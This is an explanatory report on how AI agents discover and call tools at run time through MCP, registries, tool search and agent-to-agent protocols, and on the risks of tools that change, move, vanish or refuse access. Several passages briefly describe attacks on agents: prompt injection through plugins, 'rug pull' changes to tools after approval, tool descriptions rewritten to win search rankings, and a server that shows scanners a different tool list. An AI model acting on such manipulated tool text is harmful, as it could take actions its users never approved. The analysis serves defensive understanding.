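# Dynamic tool discovery by AI agents and the risks of unstable tool vendors

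## What is dynamic tool discovery, and who supplies the tools?

Dynamic tool discovery lets an AI agent find out, while it runs, which outside tools it can use. In the older approach, a developer writes a list of tools into the agent before release. Discovery saves the developer that work and gives the agent access to many more tools. It also makes the agent depend on outside suppliers, who can change, move, sell or shut down a tool without asking the people who rely on it.

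An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and reports the result, and the model picks the next action until it has finished the task. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes an agent, whose model decides the steps as it goes, from an ordinary automated workflow, whose steps a programmer decided beforehand. A language model by itself only produces text, so to look something up or get something done it needs tools, which are functions outside the model, such as searching a database or sending an email.

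Suppose a user asks an agent to book the 9:15 train to Leeds on Friday and add it to the calendar. The model receives the request along with a definition of each available tool. One definition contains the name "book_train", a short plain-language description saying that the tool buys a ticket, and the input format, which consists of origin, destination, date and time. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in those fields. To buy the ticket, the application around the model must pass this call to the program that runs the booking tool. The application then adds the result, such as a confirmation number and an arrival time of 11:32, to the conversation. The model reads the result and calls a second tool, "create_event", with the train times.

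The model never inspects the code behind "book_train". It chooses the tool by its wording.

### Hosts, clients, servers and registries

The most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It defines three roles. The host is the AI application the user sees, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The client is the part of the host that connects to a server, and the host creates a separate client for each server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, Visual Studio Code creates one client for the server of Sentry, a service for tracking software errors, and another for a server that handles the files on the user's disk. Each client requests a list of available tools from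 its server, and the host combines the lists into one for the model.

Under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces the user's consent. The railway's server would therefore learn about the trip to Leeds but not the rest of the chat. The other direction is less restricted, because whatever a server's author writes in a tool definition goes to the model. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difference between MCP and conventional links between programs. Conventional links typically have static interfaces that a machine can validate, whereas in MCP, descriptions in ordinary language can influence which tool the model selects and what it puts in the fields.

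Servers can be local or remote. The host launches a local server on the user's own machine, where it usually serves only that application. A remote server runs on the supplier's computers and serves many clients at once. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) recounts that MCP's designers first had local servers in mind. The difference matters a good deal for stability. A local server is a copy that stays the same until somebody installs another version or a launch command fetches the newest one. The supplier of a remote server can replace it between two calls without changing anything on the user's machine.

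Registries are catalogues in which people and programs look up servers. The MCP project launched an official one on 8 September 2025 as a preview, with no guarantee that its data would last. According to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2025), server maintainers write their own entries, and the registry's maintainers can remove entries that contain spam, malicious code or impersonation. The registry holds no code. Each entry has a unique name, instructions for running the server, and either a pointer to a package on a public store such as npm, PyPI or Docker Hub or the address of a remote server. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, but it leaves code scanning to the package stores and downstream marketplaces, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published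 a server but very little evidence that the server is safe.

The project expects marketplaces to copy the official registry's entries periodically, perhaps once an hour, add ratings or make their own selection, and pass the result on. Host applications are not meant to read the official registry directly. Companies can also run private registries for their internal servers, so there are many catalogues. GitHub, the code-hosting company, complained that servers were scattered across registries, code repositories and community threads, and created its own registry in response. If the official maintainers delete a bad entry, it can remain in a copy until the copy's owner updates it.

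### A fixed list and a list fetched at run time

With a fixed list, the developer imports the tool definitions, packs them into the agent and publishes the package. If the railway adds a tool for reserving seats, or renames the field "date" to "travel_date", users see no difference until the developer updates the list and publishes the agent again. Microsoft says this takes days to weeks for agents in its 365 Copilot product, while changes to a list fetched from the server arrive in near real time. A fetched list can also differ from user to user. A manager may get tools that a trainee does not, so two people who inspect the same server may see different tools.

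A fixed list delays updates, but it also means somebody has to review new definitions before users get them. The list fixes only the tool's description, though, and the code on a remote server can change at any moment. If the railway renames its "date" field, an agent with the old definition keeps sending "date" and the booking fails. An agent that fetches the list at run time gets the new name and books the ticket. It would pick up a harmful change to the description just as readily, unless something in between checks for one.

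The phrase "dynamic tool discovery" covers both limited and broad versions. In a limited version, the user chooses the supplier, for example by connecting a railway's server, and the agent learns at run time only which tools that server currently offers. In a broad version, the agent searches a registry for anything that books trains and connects to a server that nobody chose beforehand.

### From plugins to a shared protocol

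OpenAI began letting outside companies supply tools to its chatbot in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a supplier described its service in a small file called a manifest, which held one description for people and another for the model. Expedia, KAYAK and OpenTable were among the first suppliers. Users picked their plugins at the start of a conversation, so the model did not find tools itself, but third parties were already writing text for it to act on. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a model reads), send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI has since withdrawn the plugins.

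Function calling followed in June 2023. It let developers describe their own functions to the model, which OpenAI had trained to detect when a request needed one and return the arguments in a set format. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the model turns a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday into a call to a function named "send_email", with a recipient and a text. This made tool calls far more dependable, but developers still had to supply the tools themselves, writing the list and connecting each service by hand. OpenAI also warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could lead the model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real-world effects.

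MCP was designed to avoid the custom work that each new data source required, a problem Anthropic described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under a common protocol, a railway that writes one server can reach every application that has a client. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the database Postgres, among others. Its rival OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported, and Google and Microsoft products followed.

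On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people had contributed to the project by November. The protocol now has a neutral owner in the foundation, but the servers still belong to whoever wrote them.

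Agents can also discover other agents. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025, and the protocol joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the publisher's web domain. Other agents read it and hand over tasks without a person in between. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A differs from MCP in that the caller sees only a card, a task number and progress reports, not the other agent's tools, memory or model. If the user's agent hands the trip to Leeds to a travel company's agent, the user also depends on that agent's suppliers without knowing who they are.

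### The parties behind one tool call

Even without a second agent, buying the one train ticket through a remote server can involve seven parties.

| Party | What it supplies for the booking | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model that picks the tool and fills in the fields | How the model behaves, and how long it stays available |
| Client maker | The application that holds the conversation and sends the call | Which servers it accepts, and what it asks the user to approve |
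| Registry | The entry that led to the server | The entry, the address in it, or whether it appears at all |
| Server author | The program that offers "book_train" | The tool's description, input format and code |
| Package authors | Ready-made code inside that program | Code that the server author may never have read |
| Hosting company | The computers on which the server runs | Price, address and hours of service |
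| Service behind the tool | The railway's booking system | Its interface, its terms, and who may use it |

The calendar entry adds another server author, set of packages, host and service. If no company fills two roles and one registry lists both servers, the errand depends on eleven parties. In practice, roles overlap. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and the Claude Desktop application, and a railway may well write and host its own server. But a volunteer who has no contract with the railway may just as easily have written it. The railway could then change its booking system and break the tool without knowing the tool existed.

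Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in their study of security. They sort attacks on MCP by the part of the system that should stop them, and distinguish six layers, each with its own owner: the model provider, the host, the client software, the server, the network connection, and the registry and the rest of the supply chain. They don't give the railway's booking system its own layer, which is reasonable in a study of attacks, but a study of reliability should include it because the agent can't book anything without it.

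The model provider is also a supplier, though it is easy to overlook. In the same announcement that introduced function calling, OpenAI told developers that requests to certain older models would fail after a set date. After hearing from customers, it postponed the cut-off from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest.

### Four kinds of vendor instability

In this report, a vendor is anyone who supplies one of these pieces, whether a large company or a single volunteer. Vendors can fail an agent in four ways.

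A tool can change while keeping its name. The server author may reword its description, rename a field or alter its code. Most such changes are ordinary maintenance. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a harmful change made after users have approved the tool. Harmful and routine changes can look alike to the agent, because a familiar name comes with new text or behaviour in either case.

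**The tool moves or changes owner.** Several of the early example servers, including those for GitHub, Slack, Postgres and Google Drive, have passed to the companies whose services they connect to, according to Brethof AI's *awesome-mcp-servers*, a checked list of 95 entries. Those transfers are harmless and probably an improvement. But a transfer can also give a stranger control of a trusted tool, and an agent with the old address may keep using an unmaintained copy.

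A tool can stop working because a volunteer loses interest, a company fails, or a large vendor cuts back its products. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* contain an example of the last case. On 30 April 2026, Google announced that its registry would drop support for MCP servers and tools, and it did so on 30 July, less than eight months after the registry had opened in preview. The servers of supported Google services remained reachable by another route, but users could no longer list them or switch them on or off through the registry. Software that relied on the registry for discovery had three months to find another way.

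**Access is refused.** The tool works, but not for everyone. In August 2026 Microsoft opened a remote server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, to general use. Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor could not connect because Microsoft's login system lacked two methods by which an unfamiliar client can register itself, according to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026). Vendors can also refuse access deliberately because of a commercial dispute, a breach of terms or a user's location.

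All four can happen without an attacker. An attacker gains most from changing a tool or taking over its ownership, because the agent keeps calling a tool that the attacker controls. Shutdowns and refusals usually come from a vendor's own decisions or faults, though an attacker can also knock a server offline. They tend to produce an error message, whereas a changed tool may keep returning plausible answers. With dynamic discovery, a shutdown can still lead to an attack, because an agent that has lost its train-booking tool may look for another, and the next server in the registry may belong to anyone.

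## How does an agent find and call a tool while it is running?

To find and call a tool, the client and the server exchange a few short messages, most of which the user may not see.

In the earlier example of the train to Leeds, suppose the user starts from London, the host application already has the address of the railway's remote server, and both sides follow the current MCP revision, dated 28 July 2026.

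### From the tool list to the ticket

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a convention in which every request has an identifying number and the reply repeats it. The client can connect and ask for the tool list in a single step:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
 "params": {"_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
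     {"name": "travel-assistant", "version": "1.0"},
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The "_meta" block gives the protocol version, the name of the client software and the optional features it supports (here, none). Every request needs this block, but the later examples omit it to save space. The server replies with its tools:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
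   "tools": [{
     "name": "book_train",
     "description": "Buy a train ticket for a route, date and time",
     "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
       "properties": {
         "origin": {"type": "string"},
         "destination": {"type": "string"},
         "date": {"type": "string"},
         "time": {"type": "string"}},
       "required": ["origin", "destination", "date", "time"]}}],
   "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "public"}}
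```

The host copies this definition into the context window, the text the model can read at one time, next to the user's request. The host also adds definitions from other servers, and tool names can clash because each has to be unique only within its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart. The prefix shouldn't come from the name a server gives itself, since two servers can use the same one.

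The model now picks "book_train" and writes its tool call. The client turns that into a request to the server:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_train",
   "arguments": {"origin": "London", "destination": "Leeds",
                 "date": "2026-12-11", "time": "09:15"}}}
```

The server checks the fields, buys the ticket and returns the result:

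```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "Booked. Confirmation R7K2Q. Arrives 11:32."}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The host adds the text to the conversation, and the model goes on to the calendar.

If the server needs more information to finish a call, such as whether the user wants a flexible fare, it returns a result of the type "input_required" containing the question. The client gets the answer and resends the call with it attached. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase described this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The server's author decides whether to include such questions.

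A tool call can fail in two ways. If the call gives a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation. Clients should pass this to the model, which can correct the date and try again. If the railway has removed "book_train", the server returns a protocol error with a message such as "Unknown tool". Clients can choose whether to pass this on, because a model can seldom fix the problem, so the model may never receive an explanation when a vendor withdraws a tool.

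### How a client learns that the list has changed

The reply with the tool list contained a field called "ttlMs", set to 300,000 milliseconds, so the client may reuse its copy of the list for five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines the number as a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time is up.

Suppose the client fetches the list at 10:00 and the railway renames "date" to "travel_date" at 10:01. A client that relies only on the timer can keep sending "date" until 10:05. A client may fetch the list early if a call fails in a suspicious way, but it doesn't have to. If the server can't be reached at 10:05, the client may keep using the old copy.

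A client that wants to know sooner can open a subscription. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), it sends a request called "subscriptions/listen" that names the kinds of change it cares about, and the server keeps the reply open. When the tools change, the server sends this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"}
```

The notice contains only that and a tag that identifies the subscription. It doesn't identify the tool that changed or give a reason. The client has to discard its copy and fetch the full list again, and it has to compare the two versions itself to find out what changed.

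Clients don't have to make that comparison. In the sample code in Model Context Protocol's guide *Subscribe to changes*, the client responds to a notice by fetching the new list and logging how many tools it contains, without involving the user. A developer who copies this code unchanged will have an agent that takes in new definitions as soon as the supplier publishes them.

The notice may also fail to arrive or have no effect. Under the specification, servers that announce support for it should send it but are not required to. In the thread *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users discussed a report that the editor did not act on such notices during a session. One commenter explained that a user would then have to restart the session to see tools that appear after a login, and suggested checking whether the notice had reached the editor. An agent's copy of the list can therefore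 be older than its developer assumes, even when the server works correctly.

### What the revision of July 2026 changed

In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server had to complete a handshake before any real request, agreeing on a protocol version and listing the optional features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client repeated in every later message, so the server had to keep a record of each client. According to the proposal to drop the handshake, published by Model Context Protocol, this caused trouble for suppliers with many machines, because a client's requests had to keep reaching the machine that held its record, and the session was lost if that machine failed.

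Sessions also had no agreed length, as *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) documents. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit. A server that stored a shopping cart in the session would therefore lose it between two calls from ChatGPT, and would share it among all open conversations in a desktop application. Few servers depended on sessions anyway. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP server projects, which a language model classified for the proposal, 90% made no use of the session number in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

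The July revision removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now includes everything the server needs to process it, so any of the supplier's machines can answer. This makes remote servers more reliable, but while the supplier is updating its machines one by one, two calls a second apart might reach different versions of the same tool.

A server that needs to keep information between calls now returns an explicit identifier. A seat-reservation tool might return "hold_81f3", and the model would pass that text to the payment tool. The identifier becomes part of the conversation, so it survives an application restart if the conversation does. But if the host shortens a long conversation and removes the identifier, the agent loses track of the seat it reserved.

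A client can learn about a server before using it by sending a new request called "server/discover". All servers must support this request, but clients don't have to send it. The reply lists the protocol versions and features that the server supports, its name and, optionally, natural-language instructions for the model on how to use the server. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify the name and version a server reports, so clients should not base security decisions on them. The request cannot find new servers, because a client can only send it to an address it already has.

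The client now also declares its optional features, which the specification calls capabilities, in every request. These determine how a server may respond. For example, a server can't ask the user to fill in a form unless the client has declared that it can show one. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol Python library lets a tool return an interactive panel to clients that can display it and plain text to the rest.

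However, capabilities do not decide which tools appear in the list. Under the final specification, servers may not vary the list between connections or change it as a side effect of another request. They may vary it by the credentials sent with the request, so a manager's login can still bring up more tools than a trainee's. Under the old rules, a database server could hide its "query" tool until the agent had called "connect_database". Now it must list both from the start and reject a query that arrives without a valid connection.

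This rule makes discovery more predictable and reduces the number of requests it requires. An agent may start many subagents, helper agents that each handle part of a task. When lists could differ between sessions, every subagent had to fetch its own list from every server. With 20 subagents and 10 servers, that meant 200 requests instead of the 10 needed now. If a server marks its list as "public", shared gateways can also store it and serve it to other users, so one outdated or harmful definition may reach many agents before the copy expires.

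Nothing in the message format enforces this rule. Clients should name their software in each request, so a dishonest server could show one tool list to a security scanner and another to everyone else.

The revision was itself an abrupt change by a supplier, because Alexander's proposal removed sessions without a transition period. The justification was that servers could stay on the older version until they were ready and clients could support both. A client that gets an error from an older server can fall back to the handshake. The project has since adopted a minimum notice of twelve months for future removals, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

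### Searching a large set of known tools

Everything so far concerns the narrowest level of dynamic discovery, where somebody has already connected the servers. At the next level, tool retrieval, the agent searches a large catalogue of known tools and loads only a few. At the widest level, the agent adds a server that nobody chose beforehand.

Agents use retrieval because tool definitions take up space in the text a model reads. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates in *Tool search tool* that the definitions for a typical set of five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) use about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. Searching typically cuts this by more than 85%, which would leave roughly 8,000. Anthropic also reports that models choose tools more accurately from a short list.

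In Anthropic's version, the developer still sends every definition with every request, up to 10,000 of them, but marks most as deferred. At first the model sees only a search tool and the tools that were not deferred. When it needs another tool, it writes a search, and Anthropic's servers return up to five matches unless the model asks for a different limit. The full definitions of those tools then enter the conversation, and the model calls one in the usual way. The feature is on by default in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, according to the company's guide *Scale to many tools with tool search*. Tools the agent has found remain available until the toolkit condenses the part of the conversation where they appeared, and then the agent has to search again. If a supplier has reworded a description in the meantime, the second search may return a different tool.

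Anthropic offers two built-in ways to search for tools. One matches patterns of characters. The pattern "train" finds "book_train", but it also finds "log_training_session" and misses a tool described as "Purchase rail tickets". The other, BM25, is a long-established formula that ranks texts by how often they contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight. Both search the names and descriptions of each tool and its input fields.

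OpenAI's models have a similar feature, and OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two versions of it. In a hosted search, OpenAI searches the tools that the developer declared in the request. In a client-executed search, the model sends a search request and the developer's application carries it out. OpenAI recommends the client-executed version when the available tools depend on the project or customer. The application can search any catalogue, so whether it searches only known tools or also finds unknown ones depends on how the developer wrote the lookup.

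### How retrieval by embeddings works

Many catalogues need a search that recognises "rail tickets" as a match for "train". Neither of Anthropic's built-in methods does this, but developers can add their own search that uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specialised model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator computes and stores an embedding for each tool description in advance. When the agent searches, the software computes an embedding for the query and returns the tools whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

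The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Treat each list of numbers as an arrow, or vector, starting from zero. The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together:

cosine(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂) / (|q| × |d|)

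Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a text concerns trains and the second how much it concerns paying, though single numbers in real embeddings rarely have such a clear meaning. The query "buy a ticket for the 9:15 to Leeds" becomes (0.8, 0.6), which has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The three tool vectors below also have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.

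| Tool description | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a train ticket | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Look up train times | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Pay an invoice | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

If the search returns only the ticket and timetable tools, the invoice tool is effectively unavailable to the model for this task.

For a given query, a tool's score depends only on its description, which the supplier writes. The tool's code, price, owner and past reliability don't affect the score. If the supplier of the timetable tool rewrote its description so that the embedding became (0.8, 0.6), the tool would score 1.00 and rank above the one that sells tickets, even though it still couldn't sell them. A tool whose server shut down last week keeps its score until someone removes it from the catalogue. If a supplier changes a description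 but the operator doesn't recompute the embedding, the search still ranks the tool by the old text.

Keyword search also depends on the supplier's wording. Anthropic advises developers to put common keywords in their descriptions, and notes that "search_slack_messages" turns up for a wider range of requests than "query_slack". This advice is sensible for an honest developer, but it would help a dishonest one just as much. An operator can add filters, such as a list of trusted vendors or a check that the server still responds, but these are separate from the similarity score.

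In Anthropic's system, a search that finds no matching tools returns an empty list. An agent that can use only known tools must then continue without one or ask the user.

### Adding a new server in the middle of a task

Docker, a company known for software that runs programs in isolated packages called containers, makes a gateway that sits between the agent and the MCP servers. Since November 2025, the gateway has offered the agent tools for managing those servers. The two main ones, described in Docker's *Dynamic MCP*, are "mcp-find", which searches Docker's catalogue by name or description, and "mcp-add", which adds a server to the current session. Other tools change a server's settings or remove it.

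If an agent without a train tool had to book the trip to Leeds, it could search the catalogue for "train", pick a server from the results and add it. The gateway would start the server and obtain its tools, and the agent would buy the ticket without the user opening a settings file. In Docker's launch demonstration (2025), an agent added a server for the search engine DuckDuckGo this way and used it to run a search. That server needed no configuration, so the gateway only had to download and start it.

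The agent can also add a server without loading its tool definitions into the context window, then search for the tools and run them by name through a general tool called "mcp-exec". The July revision appears to rule out changing the tool list as a side effect of a call, which mcp-add does when it adds new tools to the gateway's list. Running tools through mcp-exec leaves the list unchanged, so this design may last longer. Docker still labels the whole feature experimental but turns it on automatically for clients that connect to its toolkit. Servers added by the agent disappear when the session ends.

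Docker's catalogue is much safer than an open registry. At launch it held about 270 selected servers. Docker builds, signs and maintains the servers itself, and runs them in containers with limited access to the user's machine. Companies can also assemble private catalogues, including from the community registry, but the quality of the selection then depends on the company.

A related product gives Docker's own agent software a catalogue of remote servers. According to Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool*, the catalogue is built into each release of the software, and a server in one release may be missing from the next. The catalogue stays the same between releases, but the code running on the servers may change, as with any remote server.

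### Where a person approves something, and where nobody does

MCP lets the model choose which tools to call. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that host applications should show which tools the model has and ask for confirmation before operations. The server cannot detect whether a host application follows these recommendations.

| Event | What a person has approved | What can happen with no approval |
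|---|---|---|
| A connected server adds or rewords a tool | The server, when someone first connected it | The new definition reaches the model |
| The agent searches a known catalogue | The contents of the catalogue, through the developer | The ranking, and which few tools the model sees |
| The agent adds a new server | The catalogue's entries, through its owner; access to an account, if the server needs one | Adding a server that needs no login |
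| The agent calls a tool | The call, if the host asks | Any call that a user or developer approved in advance |

Approval in advance can cover more than the user intended. An example in Anthropic's guide uses a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name, to approve all tools from one server. This spares the user repeated confirmation requests, but the wildcard would also match any tool the server adds later. Docker's gateway carries the same risk. A host that prompts the user before every call would do so before mcp-add, and the user could see which server the agent is trying to add. If the user has already approved all of the gateway's tools, the host would add the server without prompting them.

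When an agent adds a server, the login is often the clearest checkpoint. For example, Docker's gateway asks the user to authorise access to the note-taking service Notion through OAuth, a standard that lets people grant a program access to an account without giving it their password. For servers in the remote catalogue, the agent has to wait until the user agrees or cancels. The software then saves the permission and reuses it in later runs, so the user may see the request only once.

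Servers without a login skip this step, and the agent can use them as soon as it has enabled them. The login is there to protect the user's account, not to review the server, so a person gets involved only if the supplier requires a login. A harmful server could keep people out of the process by not requiring an account. Developers who use Docker's catalogue of remote servers can restrict the agent to named servers or block particular ones. Docker also advises them to set explicit permissions for writing files and running commands, so that a badly chosen server can't take data out unnoticed.

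## What does discovery add to an agent's abilities and reach?

Tool search made models from 2025 more accurate, but in tests of newer models it has mainly cut costs. The agent also depends on how well the search works. A growing share of the tools people install can change the outside world as well as read from it.

### Measured gains in accuracy and cost

In November 2025, Anthropic ran internal tests of its Claude models with a large library of MCP tools, either loading every tool definition at the start or letting the model search for tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a similar comparison from March 2026, on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 servers connected.

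Arcade, which runs a tool platform for businesses, tested newer models in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026). The researchers filled test accounts on Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other services with invented records and had agents carry out multi-step office tasks. The agents had a fixed list of 100 tools in half of the runs and had to search the same 100 in the other half. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6-luna, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.

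| Model | Success with all definitions loaded | Success with search | Tokens with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | 85% fewer in an example setup |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 85% fewer in an example setup |
| GPT-5.4 | No score given | The same | 47% fewer |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 273 of 327 runs | 276 of 327 runs | 17% fewer (input only) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 81 runs | 74 of 81 runs | 40% fewer (input only) |

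Tool search removed 42% of Opus 4.5's errors and 49% of Opus 4's. Opus 4.5 gained only 8.6 points, compared with 25 for Opus 4, mainly because it made fewer errors to begin with. GPT-5.6-luna and Sonnet 5 each did about as well without search as with it. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but they suggest that these last two models, which their makers have since superseded, could already choose from 100 tools without search.

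The savings in money are smaller than the savings in tokens because an agent resends the same definitions on every turn, and model providers charge much less for repeated text. GPT-5.6-luna costs $0.20 per million new input tokens and $0.02 per million repeated ones. Codex's bill fell by 5.5%, which could be chance, and Claude Code's by 21.8%. In the Claude Code runs, Arcade's search system also kept large tool results out of the conversation, so search doesn't explain the whole saving.

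Each search also adds a turn. On short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, searching used a median of 22% more input than a fixed list, and tasks with three searches used 32% more. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper for catalogues of fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

The largest benefit of discovery may be that it lets an agent do tasks that a fixed list of tools rules out, but none of these tests measures this. Arcade's catalogue has about 8,200 tools, and their definitions come to 1.76 million tokens, more than any model in the company's tests could read at once. The median Arcade customer sets up an agent's connection with 30 tools. If that list leaves out the expenses tool, the agent can't file an expense claim, however good the model is. The experiment couldn't detect this benefit because both groups of runs had the same 100 tools.

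### Why a longer list can lead to worse choices

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 tools for managing private cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens for models such as Qwen3-MAX. As definitions filled more of the context window, models more often picked unsuitable tools and wrote malformed calls. The share of requests in which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its fields.

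Similar tools cause errors even in a short list. Anthropic gives the example of "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel", which a model can easily mix up. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered five models a choice of two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in tool name or server name, every model picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. The ranking of search results may therefore decide which supplier's tool an agent calls.

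Tools on unrelated subjects seem to do less harm. In *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, adding as many as nine such tools did not raise the cost of completing a task.

Small models can also focus on the right tool and still not call it. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces an answer, in cases where a model had called the wrong tool. In 80% of these cases, the right tool's definition had received the most attention. Moving or repeating that definition fixed at most 23% of the errors, while intervening in the later step, where the model turns what it has read into a choice, fixed 59% to 91%. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If the weakness lies in that later step, a better model could overcome it without a shorter list, which would fit the results for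 GPT-5.6-luna and Sonnet 5.

### When the search misses a tool

Recent models still struggle with large catalogues of overlapping tools. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated services in 42 fields, including tools with overlapping functions and incomplete or outdated descriptions. The best performer, Codex with GPT-5.5, found 90% of the tools it needed, but only a fifth of the tools it loaded were relevant, and it completed 42% of the tasks. Sonnet 5 found 77% of the tools it needed and completed 30% of the tasks.

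Qiao and colleagues then ran a separate test with an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in which they gradually removed the surplus tools. Success rose with each cut, and also giving the model the ideal sequence of tools brought no further gain. For that model, at least, surplus tools were a bigger obstacle than planning.

Other work points to the same weakness. Partee and colleagues cite LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 527 tools on live servers, in which retrieval errors caused nearly half of all failures. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method chose tools less accurately as the library grew from 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 tools, though the model had only 4 billion parameters.

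Search misses most affect tasks that need several tools, because one missing tool can stop the whole task. If a search finds each needed tool with probability p, and the misses are independent, it finds all n of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 6, this is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so almost half of such tasks would lack at least one tool they need.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often the first 16 results of a tool search contained every tool a task needed. One test set, AppWorld, has 456 functions from simulated everyday apps, and a typical task needs six. Search methods that were not trained on these functions and made at most one language-model call per task found the complete set for fewer than 10% of tasks. A method that Zhang trained on 90 example tasks reached 33%. Another, in which a language model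 browsed the catalogue app by app, reached 30% but took about five minutes per task. The second test set, MCP-Bench, has 257 tools from real MCP servers. It was easier, and the trained method reached 58%.

Two research systems from 2025, RAG-MCP and MCP-Zero, let agents search for MCP tools. MCP-Zero first searches for a suitable server, then for a tool on it. When Zhang reran MCP-Zero, it found all the tools needed for 24% of the MCP-Bench tasks and for none of the AppWorld tasks. The original might do better, because Zhang used a different embedding model in place of the commercial one and described each server only by name.

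Zhang then had an agent attempt 60 AppWorld tasks with the tools the trained method had returned. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which it had all the tools it needed, and 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the right tools for those 39, it completed 26, so missing tools explain most of the failures.

The missing tool is often one the user never mentioned. A railway's booking tool might require a passenger number that only a second tool can look up, and a search for "buy a ticket to Leeds" is unlikely to find the second tool. In Zhang's tests, the browsing method usually found the function the request named but missed the functions that supplied its inputs.

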